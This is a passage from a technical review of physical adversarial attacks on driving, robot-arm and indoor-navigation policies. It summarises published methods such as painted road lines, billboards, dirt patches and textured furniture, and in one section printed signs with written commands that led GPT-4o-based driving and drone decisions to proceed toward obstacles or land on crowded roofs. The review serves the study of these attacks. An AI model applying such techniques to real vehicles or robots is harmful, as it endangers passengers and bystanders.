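Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, used an object fixed to the ground to bring a car to a state the attacker chose. The car's driving policy was trained with an actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm in CarRacing, a simple racing game viewed from above. The policy received the last four grey-scale images and controlled steering, acceleration and braking.

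The attacker specifies the goal as an image *o*target of the scene as it should look at the end, for instance with the car off the road. The attack then solves

min Σₖ ‖ *o*ₖ − *o*target ‖²,  with every pixel of *p* between −ε and ε

where *a*ₖ = π(*o*ₖ ⊕ *p*),  *o*ₖ₊₁ = *f̂*(*o*ₖ, *a*ₖ),  *c*ₖ₊₁ = *h*(*c*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

The sum covers all 25 steps, so the attack does better by reaching the target early and staying there. The car's state *c* consists of its position, velocity and steering angle. The attacker is assumed to know the rule *h* that updates *c*, but has to learn the function *f̂* that predicts the next image.

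To learn *f̂*, Buddareddygari and colleagues recorded many runs of the victim policy with random noise added to its actions. Without the noise, the data would contain few images of a car leaving the road, which is what the attack is meant to cause. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can redraw the image from that list. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the next list from the current one and the action. The recurrent network outputs a mixture of five bell curves instead of a single prediction.

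Each round of the attack starts the same simulated run again and repeats four operations at every step:

1. Work out from the car's state where the rectangle holding the pattern lies in the current view.
2. Warp the pattern to that position by a homography and paste it into the image with a mask, as in the pasting formula of the previous section.
3. Let the policy choose an action for the altered image.
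4. Predict the next image with *f̂* and add its squared difference from the target image to the loss.

After 25 steps, the attacker backpropagates the total loss from the last step to the first and adjusts the one shared pattern. The attack ran 1,000 such rounds. In the published algorithm, the simulator supplies the image for the next step and the predicted image is used only to compute the loss, so prediction errors don't accumulate. The explicit link between steps is the car's state, which determines where the pattern appears next.

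The pattern covered 25 × 30 pixels. Buddareddygari and colleagues compared it with random patterns of the same size in three scenarios. They measured the action error (the mean squared difference between actions with and without the object) and the change in total reward over the 25 steps.

| Scenario | Action error, random | Action error, optimized | Reward change, random | Reward change, optimized |
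|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.7% | −32.2% |

On the straight, a random pattern caused half as much action error as the optimized one but did not reduce the car's reward. In the right turn, the optimized pattern caused only a third more action error than the random one but reduced the reward by three times as much. The direction and timing of the errors evidently matter more than their size.

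The car reached the target location in all three scenarios, but not the target orientation. On the straight, it ended partly off the road, whereas the target image showed it entirely off. Buddareddygari and colleagues don't report a success rate over many starting positions, and each round replays the same start. The results therefore show that such patterns exist for particular situations, but give little evidence of how often one would work on a car that arrives differently.

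### When the object leaves the view

The attack depends on the object staying in sight. Buddareddygari and colleagues moved the finished pattern around on the straight without optimizing it again. It worked as well or better closer to the track, and worse when it was far enough away that part of it fell outside the image.

They also varied the time window. With the largest pattern bound, the final loss fell from 0.081 for 15 steps to 0.076 for 25, then rose to 0.078 for 30, while the action error dropped from 0.126 at 25 steps to 0.093 at 30. The object leaves the scene between steps 25 and 30. From then on, the mask is empty and the policy receives the ordinary image, so the term ∂π/∂*p* in the earlier equation is zero. The pattern can affect those last steps only through where it has left the car, and the policy can steer back. An attacker who wants the car to stay at the target must therefore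 choose a target that the car can reach while the object is visible and from which it won't soon recover.

The largest bound, ε = 0.9, is very loose because pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a bound of 0.1, the optimized pattern produced an action error of 0.064 over 25 steps, the same as a random pattern without that bound. The attacker also needed access to the full policy. The top-down view removes most of the geometric difficulty because an object on the ground moves and turns in the image but does not grow or flatten like a billboard seen through a windshield. The experiments ran only in simulation, on a track with no other cars.

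### A patch made from the start of a run

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a run an attacker needs to see to attack a VLA. The attacker observes the first *K* frames, optimizes one patch on them, and leaves it in place for the rest of the run. The attacker also needs some internal information from the model, including its attention maps, which indicate the image regions the model weighs most for each word of the instruction.

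Wang and colleagues put the patch where attention to the instruction was strongest in the last observed frame. They then optimized it to move the model's attention away from the objects the instruction names and to turn the predicted movement toward whichever of 100 sampled directions would bend the arm's path most sharply. Neither effect requires a model of what happens later, so the attack is designed to cause failure in general and can't steer the arm to a chosen end position.

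In the LIBERO simulator, with runs of up to 220 to 520 steps depending on the task suite, the OpenVLA model failed in these shares of runs:

| Frames observed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

Three earlier patch attacks, given the same 30 frames, caused failure in 44% to 64% of runs. With one of them, the robot usually strayed briefly, then recovered. Feedback also helped the robot on the Spatial suite, where short, tightly constrained movements let it correct small deviations before the end. Observing 40 frames instead of 30 slightly reduced the failure rate on three suites, perhaps because less of the run was then left to disrupt.

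These rates include failures that would have happened without a patch. In separate tests described below, the basic OpenVLA model completed only 54.2% of LIBERO-Long runs with no patch. That figure may not apply to the version Wang and colleagues attacked, which failed in only 12.0% of LIBERO-Long runs with one of the earlier patches.

Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimeter patch and mounted it in the workspace of a real robot arm, roughly facing an overhead camera. Over 50 trials per condition, success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% without the patch to 12% with it, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%. Drops this large are unlikely to be chance, but the test did not include an ordinary printed picture for comparison, so part of the effect could come from placing any unfamiliar object in view. The patch also stayed roughly facing the camera,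 so the test did not cover the changes in distance and angle that a moving agent would produce.

### What remains after the patch is gone

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured the damage that remains after the patch is removed. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that predicts actions in chunks of eight and executes each chunk in 0.4 seconds. A patch present throughout the run cut success on LIBERO-Long from 91.0% to 9.0%, while a random patch of the same size reduced it to 80.0%.

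For the main experiment, they defined the onset as the point where the patch began to change the actions clearly more than a random patch does. They saved the simulator's state at the onset and at later chunk boundaries, removed the patch, and let the same policy continue for its remaining steps. An ordinary LIBERO snapshot omits details such as the gripper controller's internal command, so they extended it until a resumed run reproduced the original exactly.

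A lower recovery rate could simply mean that larger errors do more harm, so Wu and colleagues built two controls that add errors of the same size as the patch's to the policy's normal actions. One picks a new random direction at every chunk boundary, and the other keeps a single random direction for the whole run. The table shows the share of LIBERO-Long runs that still succeeded after removal.

| Time of removal | Optimized patch | Errors in one fixed direction | Errors in changing directions | Random patch |
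|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Runs without a patch all succeeded from the same points, so a shortage of steps alone doesn't explain the losses. After five chunks, or two seconds, the gap in recovery rate between the optimized patch and the fixed-direction errors was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). On LIBERO-Goal, the recovery rate was 39.3% with the optimized patch and 85.4% with the fixed-direction errors. On LIBERO-Long, the basic OpenVLA model recovered in only 3.0% of runs after five chunks, compared with 42.4% with a random patch.

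No object left the workspace in any of these runs, and every failure came from running out of steps. The patch evidently put the arm in positions from which finishing took too long, without doing anything irreversible. Wu and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. The patch's errors may vary with the arm's position in a way that opposes the policy's corrections, which random errors would do only by chance, and their controls don't rule this out.

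The patch was digital and stayed at the same pixels in both the wrist camera's image and the third-person view. An object lying in the scene would shift in the wrist camera's image as the arm moved, so recovery rates may be higher after exposure to a printed patch.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy on states that the attack had produced, and switched to this version while the patch was still visible. On a set of LIBERO-Long states from which recovery was possible, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when they switched one chunk after onset, but only to 20.5% when they switched after five. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the policy on clean demonstrations with patches pasted in, did about as well.

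## Road markings, billboards and signs against driving policies

### Why a mark beside the lane can turn the wheel

End-to-end driving policies differ in their inputs. Dave-2, an early NVIDIA policy that several attacks target, takes the view from a dashboard camera and outputs a steering angle. One imitation-learned policy that comes with CARLA also receives the car's speed and a command such as "left at the next intersection", and it controls the throttle, brake and steering. DriveLM, a newer design, gives a vision-language model six camera images and a series of questions about the scene before the model outputs an action.

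In a conventional system, separate programs look for lane lines, vehicles and traffic signs. An advertisement beside the road is none of these, so the steering code never receives it. In an end-to-end policy, any pixel can influence the steering angle, and training determines how much. Recordings of human driving show the network which sights accompany a left or right turn, but not why the driver turned. If a curb usually appears in a certain place during left turns, the network may steer left for anything that looks like that curb.

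### Black lines painted on the road

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) attacked two driving policies in the CARLA simulator by painting plain black lines on the road, which few human drivers would find confusing. One policy had learned by imitating people driving in the simulator, and the other by reinforcement learning with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. The researchers modified the simulator to lay an image file over a square of road, so the policy saw the lines in correct perspective as the car approached and drove over them.

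A pattern was either one line with a chosen position and rotation or two parallel lines with a chosen gap. Boloor and colleagues tested the combinations of these settings on a straight road, a left-hand bend and a right-hand bend. The right-hand bend was the easiest to attack, and two lines caused worse infractions than one. Some patterns worked against both policies. The reinforcement-learned policy was easier to disrupt than the other, but it also drives worse in unfamiliar surroundings without any attack, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

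In a follow-up, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, allowed the two lines to have separate positions and rotations. A full sweep would then take 12,960 simulated drives. They estimate 45 days for this, although at their stated 20 to 40 seconds per drive it comes to between three and six days. They concentrated on the imitation-learned policy and replaced the sweep with Bayesian optimization, which needs no gradients. After each drive, the method fits a statistical model that predicts the score *f*(δ) of any untried pattern δ, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. It then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, *y*max:

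*u*(δ) = E[ max(0, *f*(δ) − *y*max) ]

A pattern can rank highly because its predicted score is good or because that prediction is very uncertain. The search tried 400 random patterns, then 600 guided ones. It found more successful patterns in 1,000 drives than a coarse sweep or a purely random search did.

The attacker also needs a score to guide the search. Counting collisions works poorly because most patterns cause none, and a near miss scores the same as a harmless drive. Boloor and colleagues compared three alternatives: the sum of the steering angles while the lines are in view, the distance between the car's path and its path on an unpainted road, and the sum of the absolute differences between the steering angles on the painted and unpainted roads. The table gives the shares of the 600 guided drives that ended in the opposite lane or in a collision. No collisions occurred on the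 left-hand bend.

| Score that the search maximized | Opposite lane, left bend | Opposite lane, straight | Opposite lane, right bend | Collision, straight | Collision, right bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1.0% | 24.5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Deviation from normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 7.5% | 95.2% |

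These rates overstate the danger of an arbitrary painted line, because a guided search keeps returning to patterns like those that have already worked, but they can still be used to compare the scores. The sum of steering angles fails on the straight road because the car swerves one way, the policy steers back, and the positive and negative angles cancel. Boloor and colleagues attribute this recovery to the policy's training, which started the car from randomly shifted positions. The absolute difference counts both the swerve and the correction, but it no longer lets the attacker choose the direction of the crash.

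They also tried to make the car take a different turn at a three-way junction without breaking any traffic rule. They gave the policy the command for the turn they wanted, recorded its steering angles, then restored the original command and searched for lines that reproduced those angles. The attack sent a car that should have turned right straight ahead in 25.9% of runs and made it turn left in 1.4%. It never made a car that should have gone straight turn left.

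Both papers investigate why the lines work by tracing the network's strongest internal responses back to the parts of the image that caused them. On a right-hand bend without the added lines, these responses came from the curve of the double yellow line, and the policy steered right at +0.58. With two black lines on the road, they came from the black lines, and the policy steered left at −0.18. On an ordinary left-hand bend, they came from the curb and looked similar to those for the black lines, and the policy steered left at −0.24. Boloor and colleagues therefore speculate that the network mistakes the lines for a curb. The steering is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is one image for each of the three cases.

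### One billboard for a whole approach

Painting a public road is conspicuous, whereas anyone with enough money can rent a billboard. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, attacked networks that steer from the current camera image alone. They start with videos of a car driving past the billboard and collect the images that a passing car might record at different speeds and on different paths. Any one drive will contain some of these images, so an image that works on nearly all of them should work on most drives. With *xᵢ* for an original frame, *xᵢ′* for the same frame with the altered billboard and *f* for the steering network, the attack maximizes the average steering error:

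*M*₀ = average over *i* of [ *f*(*xᵢ′*) − *f*(*xᵢ*) ]

The best change to the billboard differs from frame to frame, and a change that increases the error in one frame can reduce it in another. Zhou and colleagues therefore optimize the billboard over all the frames jointly. This resembles expectation over transformation, except that most of the views come from real drives toward the billboard.

The largest average steering error was 41.93 degrees with digitally altered billboards and 26.44 degrees with printed ones. Zhou and colleagues also count the share of frames in which the error exceeds a danger threshold. They base the threshold on how far a car leaves its path, calculated as *v* · *i* · sin(error) for speed *v* and time *i*. By this formula, an error of 16.24 degrees moves a car one meter sideways in 0.2 seconds at 40 mph.

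This formula assumes that the car immediately travels in the wrong direction. A real car's steering takes time to turn, and Sato and colleagues give a limit of 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second for the cars in their OpenPilot experiments. At that rate, a change of 16.24 degrees takes about 0.65 seconds, more than three times the interval Zhou and colleagues allow. The steering errors Zhou and colleagues report are therefore errors in the network's output, and the car would move less than the formula predicts.

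Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, wanted a sign that people couldn't tell from the one already there. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces a sign while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from the original. The generator improves by making signs that are harder to distinguish. Kong and colleagues added a second goal, which is to mislead the steering policy:

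*L* = *L*GAN + λ · β · exp( −*d* / β )

Here *L*GAN is small when the sign looks like the original, *d* measures how far the sign changes the policy's steering, λ sets the weight of the attack and β sets how quickly the benefit of a stronger attack levels off. The exponential falls more and more slowly as the steering error grows. Once the error is large compared with β, increasing it further barely lowers the loss, and training can improve the sign's appearance instead.

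In each round of Kong and colleagues' attack, a generator produces a new sign. The attack pastes it over the original in each frame of a short video using a homography, runs the policy on the whole video, and uses the resulting gradient to update the generator. Because the generator also takes features from the policy's image-processing layers as input, the attacker needs full access to the policy. Kong and colleagues attacked Dave-2 and two other steering networks, which they first adapted to take 20 frames at once and retrained. The largest average steering error was 21.85 degrees in digital tests and 19.17 degrees in physical ones.

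Both billboard attacks optimize over recorded drives, which leave out the feedback between the car's actions and its later views. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving with Fast and Differentiable Image Compositing*, which again uses paint on CARLA's roads. They paste colored rectangles into recorded video with a formula that accounts for perspective and color. The formula gives a gradient for each rectangle's shape and position, so the attacker doesn't need to run the simulator for every candidate. They optimize over several recorded paths instead of one to account for the policy's corrections.

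### Dirt patches against automated lane centering

The Dirty Road Patch of Sato and colleagues attacks OpenPilot's lane centering, in which the network only detects the lane lines and a conventional controller steers between them. The high success rates below therefore don't show that the same patches would work on an end-to-end or reinforcement-learned policy.

Sato and colleagues chose dirt as a disguise because roads are often dirty and road crews often lay repair patches. An attacker dressed as a road worker could stick down a printed adhesive patch at night. They restrict the pattern in several ways:

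- The patch has the color of asphalt, and the pattern may only lighten it toward white, as dust would.
- The pattern must stay darker than the real lane lines.
- Where the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line exactly as it was.
- Only part of the patch, half of it in the main tests, may carry any pattern.

Keeping the lane lines intact makes the attack harder, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out the simplest explanation for a successful attack, that the patch hid the lane or added a new one that a person would follow too.

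The controller's calculations don't provide a usable gradient, so the attack works on the path that the controller tries to follow. If *ρₜ*(*d*) is the sideways position of that path at point *d* ahead of the car in frame *t*, the attack increases the sum of its slopes,

Σₜ Σ_*d* *ρₜ′*(*d*)

to bend the path to the left, or decreases it to bend the path to the right. A penalty on the strength of the pattern keeps the dirt faint.

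The attacker needs one recorded drive along the road and updates its images as follows:

1. Convert a recorded image to a view from above and place the patch at its fixed position on the road.
2. Convert the image back to the driver's view and run the lane-centering system to get a steering angle.
3. Feed that angle to a simple model of vehicle motion, which gives the car's next position and heading.
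4. Shift and rotate the next image from above by the difference between this position and the recorded one, and repeat.

The attacker then maps the gradients from all the frames back to the view from above and averages them into a single update to the patch, giving more weight to frames in which the patch appears larger.

Sato and colleagues tested the attack on 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, trying to push the car out of its lane to each side. The faintest dirt pattern succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases and took 0.903 seconds on average. Two stronger patterns succeeded every time, in just under 0.89 seconds. An average driver takes about 2.5 seconds to react to a road hazard, so even an attentive driver would probably respond too late. They also drew solid white lines across the same area of road, using whichever of all possible positions worked best.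 Over a length of 12 meters, the lines succeeded in 2.5% of cases, compared with the 66% reported above for the dirt.

A test in a separate simulator is stronger evidence, because it did not rely on the attack's own motion model. With a 70-meter patch, the car hit a concrete barrier on a highway or a truck on a local road from all 18 starting positions. In a test on a real car, the experimenters injected the attack's effect into the software and put no patch on the road.

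They also showed the patches to 100 people. Even with the strongest pattern, fewer than 25% would have taken over the steering before the attack began to work. With the fainter patterns, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same share as for a clean repair patch.

### Signs that work by their meaning

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can try to control them with written commands. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) places such commands in view of the cameras that feed these models. Plain commands often fail. When GPT-4o answered DriveLM's questions about a scene with pedestrians on a crossing and a sign that read "Proceed", it chose to stop, but it chose to proceed when the same word appeared in different colors.

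CHAI searches for a sign that works across many images. The attacker has no access to the victim model's parameters but can query it, and knows its task and its operator's instructions. In the first stage, another language model proposes short commands, and the attacker pastes each one into the images in high-contrast colors and returns the victim's answers to the proposing model to improve its suggestions, ending with a list of ten phrases. The second stage chooses the phrase and colors together by the cross-entropy method, which tries random combinations, keeps the best and samples the next round closer to them. Burbano and colleagues define the problem to include font, size and position, but to save queries their experiments searched only wording and color. They marked by hand where in each image an attacker could put a sign.

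The reported success rate of 81.8% against DriveLM comes from tests in which GPT-4o answered DriveLM's questions about recorded street images. A test counted as a success if the model named the action the attacker wanted, such as turning left, and no car moved. Without a sign, GPT-4o named that action in 6.2% of tests. With a sign, the rate was 81.9% on images that the search had not used, so the signs did not depend on particular scenes. The effect was much smaller on a second model, InternVL, which gave the attacker's answer on new images in 51.3% of tests with the sign and 33.1% without.

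The drone task asks GPT-4o to choose the safer of two rooftops, one crowded and one empty. The Decoder's press report *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives a success rate of 68.1% for a sign on the crowded roof, but the paper gives 72.75%. Both figures are for decisions on simulated images. In a separate flight simulation, a "Safe to land" sign on a debris-strewn roof diverted the drone to that roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

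For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robot car with a front camera and parked a second robot car in its way, so the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs, fixed them to the parked car or beside it, and photographed the scene in varied positions and lighting.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
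| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The table shows the share of tests in which the model chose to proceed. GPT-4o sometimes noted that the car might collide, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The tests scored commands for individual images, so the table doesn't show how often the robot would have crashed on a complete run. For the tests without an attack, the experimenters removed the objects that held the signs as well as the signs themselves. A blank sign, or one with unrelated words, would have been a better control.

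Unlike an optimized patch, a written command works because the model was trained to read, so it can still work when the camera, scene or even language changes. "Turn izquierda", half English and half Spanish, made GPT-4o turn left. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to fool than InternVL on new images because it reads better. If so, improving a model's reading could make this attack stronger.

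Appearance still affects success. On the rooftop task with GPT-4o, the phrases succeeded in 25.5% of tests in plain colors and 72.75% after the search over colors. A sign can also be fitted too closely to one view. Signs made for a single rooftop image succeeded in 84.4% of tests on that image but 48.4% on new ones, compared with 71.4% for signs optimized over many images.

Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary optimized patch on the rooftop task. It succeeded in 10% of tests when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%. They made this patch with full access to a third model, LLaVA, whereas their sign results are for the other two models. The low rates may reflect the model or how they made the patch, so these results don't show that optimized patterns are generally weaker than words.

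### Knowledge, appearance and complete drives

| Attack | What the attacker must have | What a passer-by sees | Was a whole drive tested? | How the victim learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted lines | A simulator in which to run the policy many times | Black lines resembling skid marks | Yes, in simulation | Imitation; one policy by reinforcement learning |
| Billboards and roadside signs | Full access to the network and video of the approach | An odd-looking billboard, or a sign close to the original | Mainly steering errors on video of drives past the sign | Imitation |
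| Dirty Road Patch | Full access to the system, the car's specifications and one recorded drive | A dirty repair patch | Yes, in simulation | Lane detector with a conventional controller |
| Written signs (CHAI) | Queries to the model and knowledge of its instructions | A readable command | For drone landing in simulation, not for driving | General vision-language model, not trained to drive |

Written signs need the least technical access, but anyone who understands the wording can recognize the attack. The dirt patch is much better disguised, but someone has to lay tens of meters of it on a road. CHAI's driving results do not show whether a car would carry out a dangerous command before its next image, or some other safety system, corrected it.

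The A3C agent in CARLA is the only one of these attacked policies trained with reinforcement learning, and Boloor and colleagues gave it less attention than the imitation-learned policy. The attack on it ran only in simulation, like the attack on the CarRacing policy described earlier.

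## Textures, objects and moving patches against robots and drones that navigate

### Indoor tasks and the problem of viewpoint

A car approaches a billboard from a direction that the road fixes in advance. A household robot can come to the same sofa from any side and at any distance, after any series of turns. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a survey, describe an indoor navigation agent as one that chooses move after move through an unfamiliar building until it issues a stop command. Researchers have attacked agents on three such tasks:

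- In object navigation, the agent receives the name of a category, such as "chair", and has to find one.
- In embodied question answering, it receives a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" and must walk to a place from which it can answer.
- In vision-and-language navigation, it follows a written description of a route.

Wang and colleagues say changes in viewpoint are a main reason early attacks on navigating agents would have had little effect in real buildings. Even the attack on the Anki robot, whose patch stayed close by, was weaker when the patch was off to one side. In a house, the attacker also doesn't know what the agent will see. Many agents also keep a memory of past views, so earlier clean images can outweigh a misleading one.

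An attacker with access to the software could avoid the problem. Consistent Attack (Ying and colleagues, 2023) adds one universal perturbation to every frame, as Tekgul and Marchal did in Atari games. The method does not meet the requirement that the change happen outside the software, though Wang and colleagues list it among physical attacks. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) also object that attackers rarely control an agent's camera. The attacks below alter the building's contents instead.

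### Altering the objects the agent has looked at

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, changed the surfaces of furniture and other objects in simulated houses. They mainly attacked PACMAN, a question-answering agent with separate modules for walking and answering. The walking module was trained first by imitation learning and then by reinforcement learning. The agent starts 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object it is asked about.

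A house holds far more objects than an attacker would want to alter, so the attack first works out which past views matter. Let *H* be the agent's recent views, *P*(*y* | *H*) the probability it gives to the correct answer *y*, and *Z* the internal features that the network computes from a view. The weight of view *t* is

*w*ₜ = max( 0, Σ mean of ∂*P*(*y* | *H*) / ∂*Z* )

where the mean runs over positions in the image and the sum over the types of feature. A large weight means that stronger features in that view would make the agent more confident of the right answer. The attack keeps the three views with the largest weights and alters the objects visible in them, of which there are at most five or six. An object's texture changes according to

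Δ*φ* = Σₖ *w*ₖ · ∇*L*,  summed over the chosen views *k* that show the object

where *φ* is the texture and *L* the attack's loss, so an object seen in several important views changes most. The loss is the probability of the correct answer plus a penalty for visible change, and the attack lowers it in up to 60 rounds.

Liu and colleagues compute the gradient with a differentiable renderer because the simulator's renderer doesn't provide gradients. They average the loss over five viewpoints spread over a half circle one meter from the object, which is expectation over transformation with a small set of views. The attack may change each pixel of a rendered image by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255.

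The table gives the share of questions that PACMAN answered correctly. MeshAdv and the method of Zeng and colleagues are earlier attacks designed for a single view of a three-dimensional scene.

| Condition | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
| Liu and colleagues | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |

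Textures made for PACMAN also reduced three other agents to between 4.3% and 8.4%. As described, each of these agents differs from PACMAN mainly in one component, such as the type of memory, so this is an easy test of whether the textures transfer between models.

On questions about where something is or what lies on it, altering the surrounding objects as well as the one asked about made the attack much stronger. Accuracy fell to 4.67%, compared with 28.51% when the attack changed only one object. On questions about color, changing a single object worked about as well. The agent seems to infer "living room" from the sofa and the laptop, but it has to look at the car to tell its color.

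Altering textures reduced PACMAN's accuracy more than altering shapes. Within the same limit on visible change, its accuracy from 30 steps away was 4.26% with altered textures and 27.14% with altered shapes. Shape attacks affected people more than texture attacks did. In a study with 600 responses, people named 32.7% of objects correctly after a shape attack and 83.3% after a texture attack.

An attacker would rarely know the question or the starting point in advance. Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack still works when either one changes, using 99 questions in five houses. With textures optimized for one question, accuracy was 8% to 10% on a different question about the same object and 7% to 8% from a different starting point, compared with 4% to 6% in the original setting. These differences amount to only a few of the 99 answers, and there is little doubt that the attack carries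 over.

### Making the agent stop early

Liu and colleagues also optimized textures to make the agent issue its stop command on the way to its goal. From 50 steps away, an undisturbed PACMAN moved 1.86 meters closer to the goal and stopped 3.82 meters short. With the altered textures, it moved only 0.10 meters closer and stopped 5.58 meters short. From 30 steps away, it finished 0.39 meters farther from the goal than it started.

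The attack made no real difference from 10 steps away, where PACMAN got only 0.10 meters closer even without interference. From 50 steps, it still covered only about a third of the distance. PACMAN navigates so poorly that an attack can't make it much worse, so the results are more informative about the answering module than about navigation.

All of these figures come from images drawn by the differentiable renderer. When Liu and colleagues saved the altered scenes and loaded them into the dataset's original renderer, the attack still worked, but less well. They attribute the drop to image compression when saving the textures, small differences between the two renderers and overfitting to the first. They did not test the attack in a real room, which would be a much larger change than switching renderers.

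### A semi-transparent patch on the thing the robot seeks

Coloring whole objects is costly because the attacker would have to repaint or replace the furniture. Chen and colleagues instead propose a patch that the attacker could print on transparent film and stick to the object the robot is looking for. Each point of the patch has a color and an opacity, so the surface underneath can show through.

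Their victim assigns object recognition to a separate network, Mask R-CNN, which outlines and labels the objects in each image. The attack tries to make this network miss the target:

1. Place simulated cameras in circles of several sizes around the object, all facing it.
2. Discard the cameras from which the network doesn't detect the object anyway.
3. Render the object with the patch from the remaining positions and raise the network's detection error by adjusting the patch's colors, with opacity held constant.
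4. Hold the colors and adjust the opacity with the same procedure.

If the patch's colors and opacity change at the same time, strong colors can get a poorly chosen opacity early on, which makes the patch conspicuous. Changing them separately avoids this.

Chen and colleagues first counted how often the network missed a television from about 120 viewpoints. It missed the unaltered television in 19.01% of them.

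| What covers the television | Views in which the network missed it |
|---|---|
| Patch with random colors | 29.75% |
| Flat patch optimized on a single view | 74.38% |
| Whole-object texture, after Liu and colleagues | 85.12% |
| Patch optimized over many views | 89.26% |
| The same, with optimized opacity | 98.35% |

The test was supposed to use only the 100 views held out from the optimization, but every rate is a whole number out of 121, so it probably includes the 20 views used to make the patch. That would slightly inflate the results. Fainter patches are less effective. An optimized texture at a uniform 20% opacity, which is nearly invisible, raised the miss rate only to 22.31%.

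Complete navigation runs in the Habitat simulator produced smaller effects. The table shows how often the robot found its target.

| Target | No attack | Whole-object texture | Semi-transparent patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100.00% | 100.00% | 60.00% |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.50% | 62.50% |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% |
| Chair | 100.00% | 100.00% | 83.33% |
| Sofa | 100.00% | 100.00% | 78.57% |
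| Toilet | 81.25% | 75.00% | 56.25% |
| Average | 94.85% | 84.44% | 72.46% |

In the television tests, the attacks fooled the network far more often than they stopped the robot from finding its target. With the whole-object texture, the network missed the television from 85% of viewpoints, yet the robot found it every time. A robot that walks around a room sees its target from many positions and may need only a few correct detections. A patch that hid the television from 98% of viewpoints caused failure in only 40% of runs. The patch also made the robot's searches less efficient, including those for the bed, which it still found as often as before.

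The averages come from few runs. Chen and colleagues describe 100 test episodes for each target, but a rate of 93.75% can't come from 100 episodes. It equals 15 out of 16, and all the rates would fit 100 episodes shared among the six targets. If so, the whole-object texture's advantage on the plant is four runs, and the semi-transparent patch's advantage on the toilet is three.

Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether people would notice the patch, and they made no physical version of it. Habitat can't render transparent materials, so the patch looked more conspicuous in the navigation runs than intended.

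### Sending an instruction-following agent elsewhere

A patch that hides a television makes the robot fail, but it doesn't let the attacker choose where the robot goes. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to control the destination. They attacked HAMT, an agent trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning that follows written instructions and keeps a history of what it has seen. HAMT moves between fixed points in scanned houses and sees a full panorama at each one.

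The attacker selects an object that fills at least 40% of one of the 36 images in a panorama, such as a sofa or cabinet, and a route *v̂*₁, *v̂*₂, … from there to a place of the attacker's choosing. The object's texture then changes to minimize

*L* = − Σₜ ln π( *v̂*ₜ | instruction, path so far, views so far )

averaged over at least five recorded trips that pass the object, each with its own instructions and earlier path. The loss is small when the agent finds each step of the attacker's route likely. In every term, the path so far already follows the attacker's route exactly. The optimization therefore never covers an agent that has obeyed some steps and missed others, which may be one reason why complete diversions are uncommon in the results.

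When the route is empty, the method becomes a stop attack. The table covers trips and instructions that the optimization did not use. R2R and RxR are sets of instructions for the same houses, but RxR's are longer, averaging 78 words to R2R's 29.

| Outcome | R2R, no attack | R2R, attack | RxR, no attack | RxR, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object (stop attack) | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
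| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Passes the attacker's destination | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Ends where the instruction says | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

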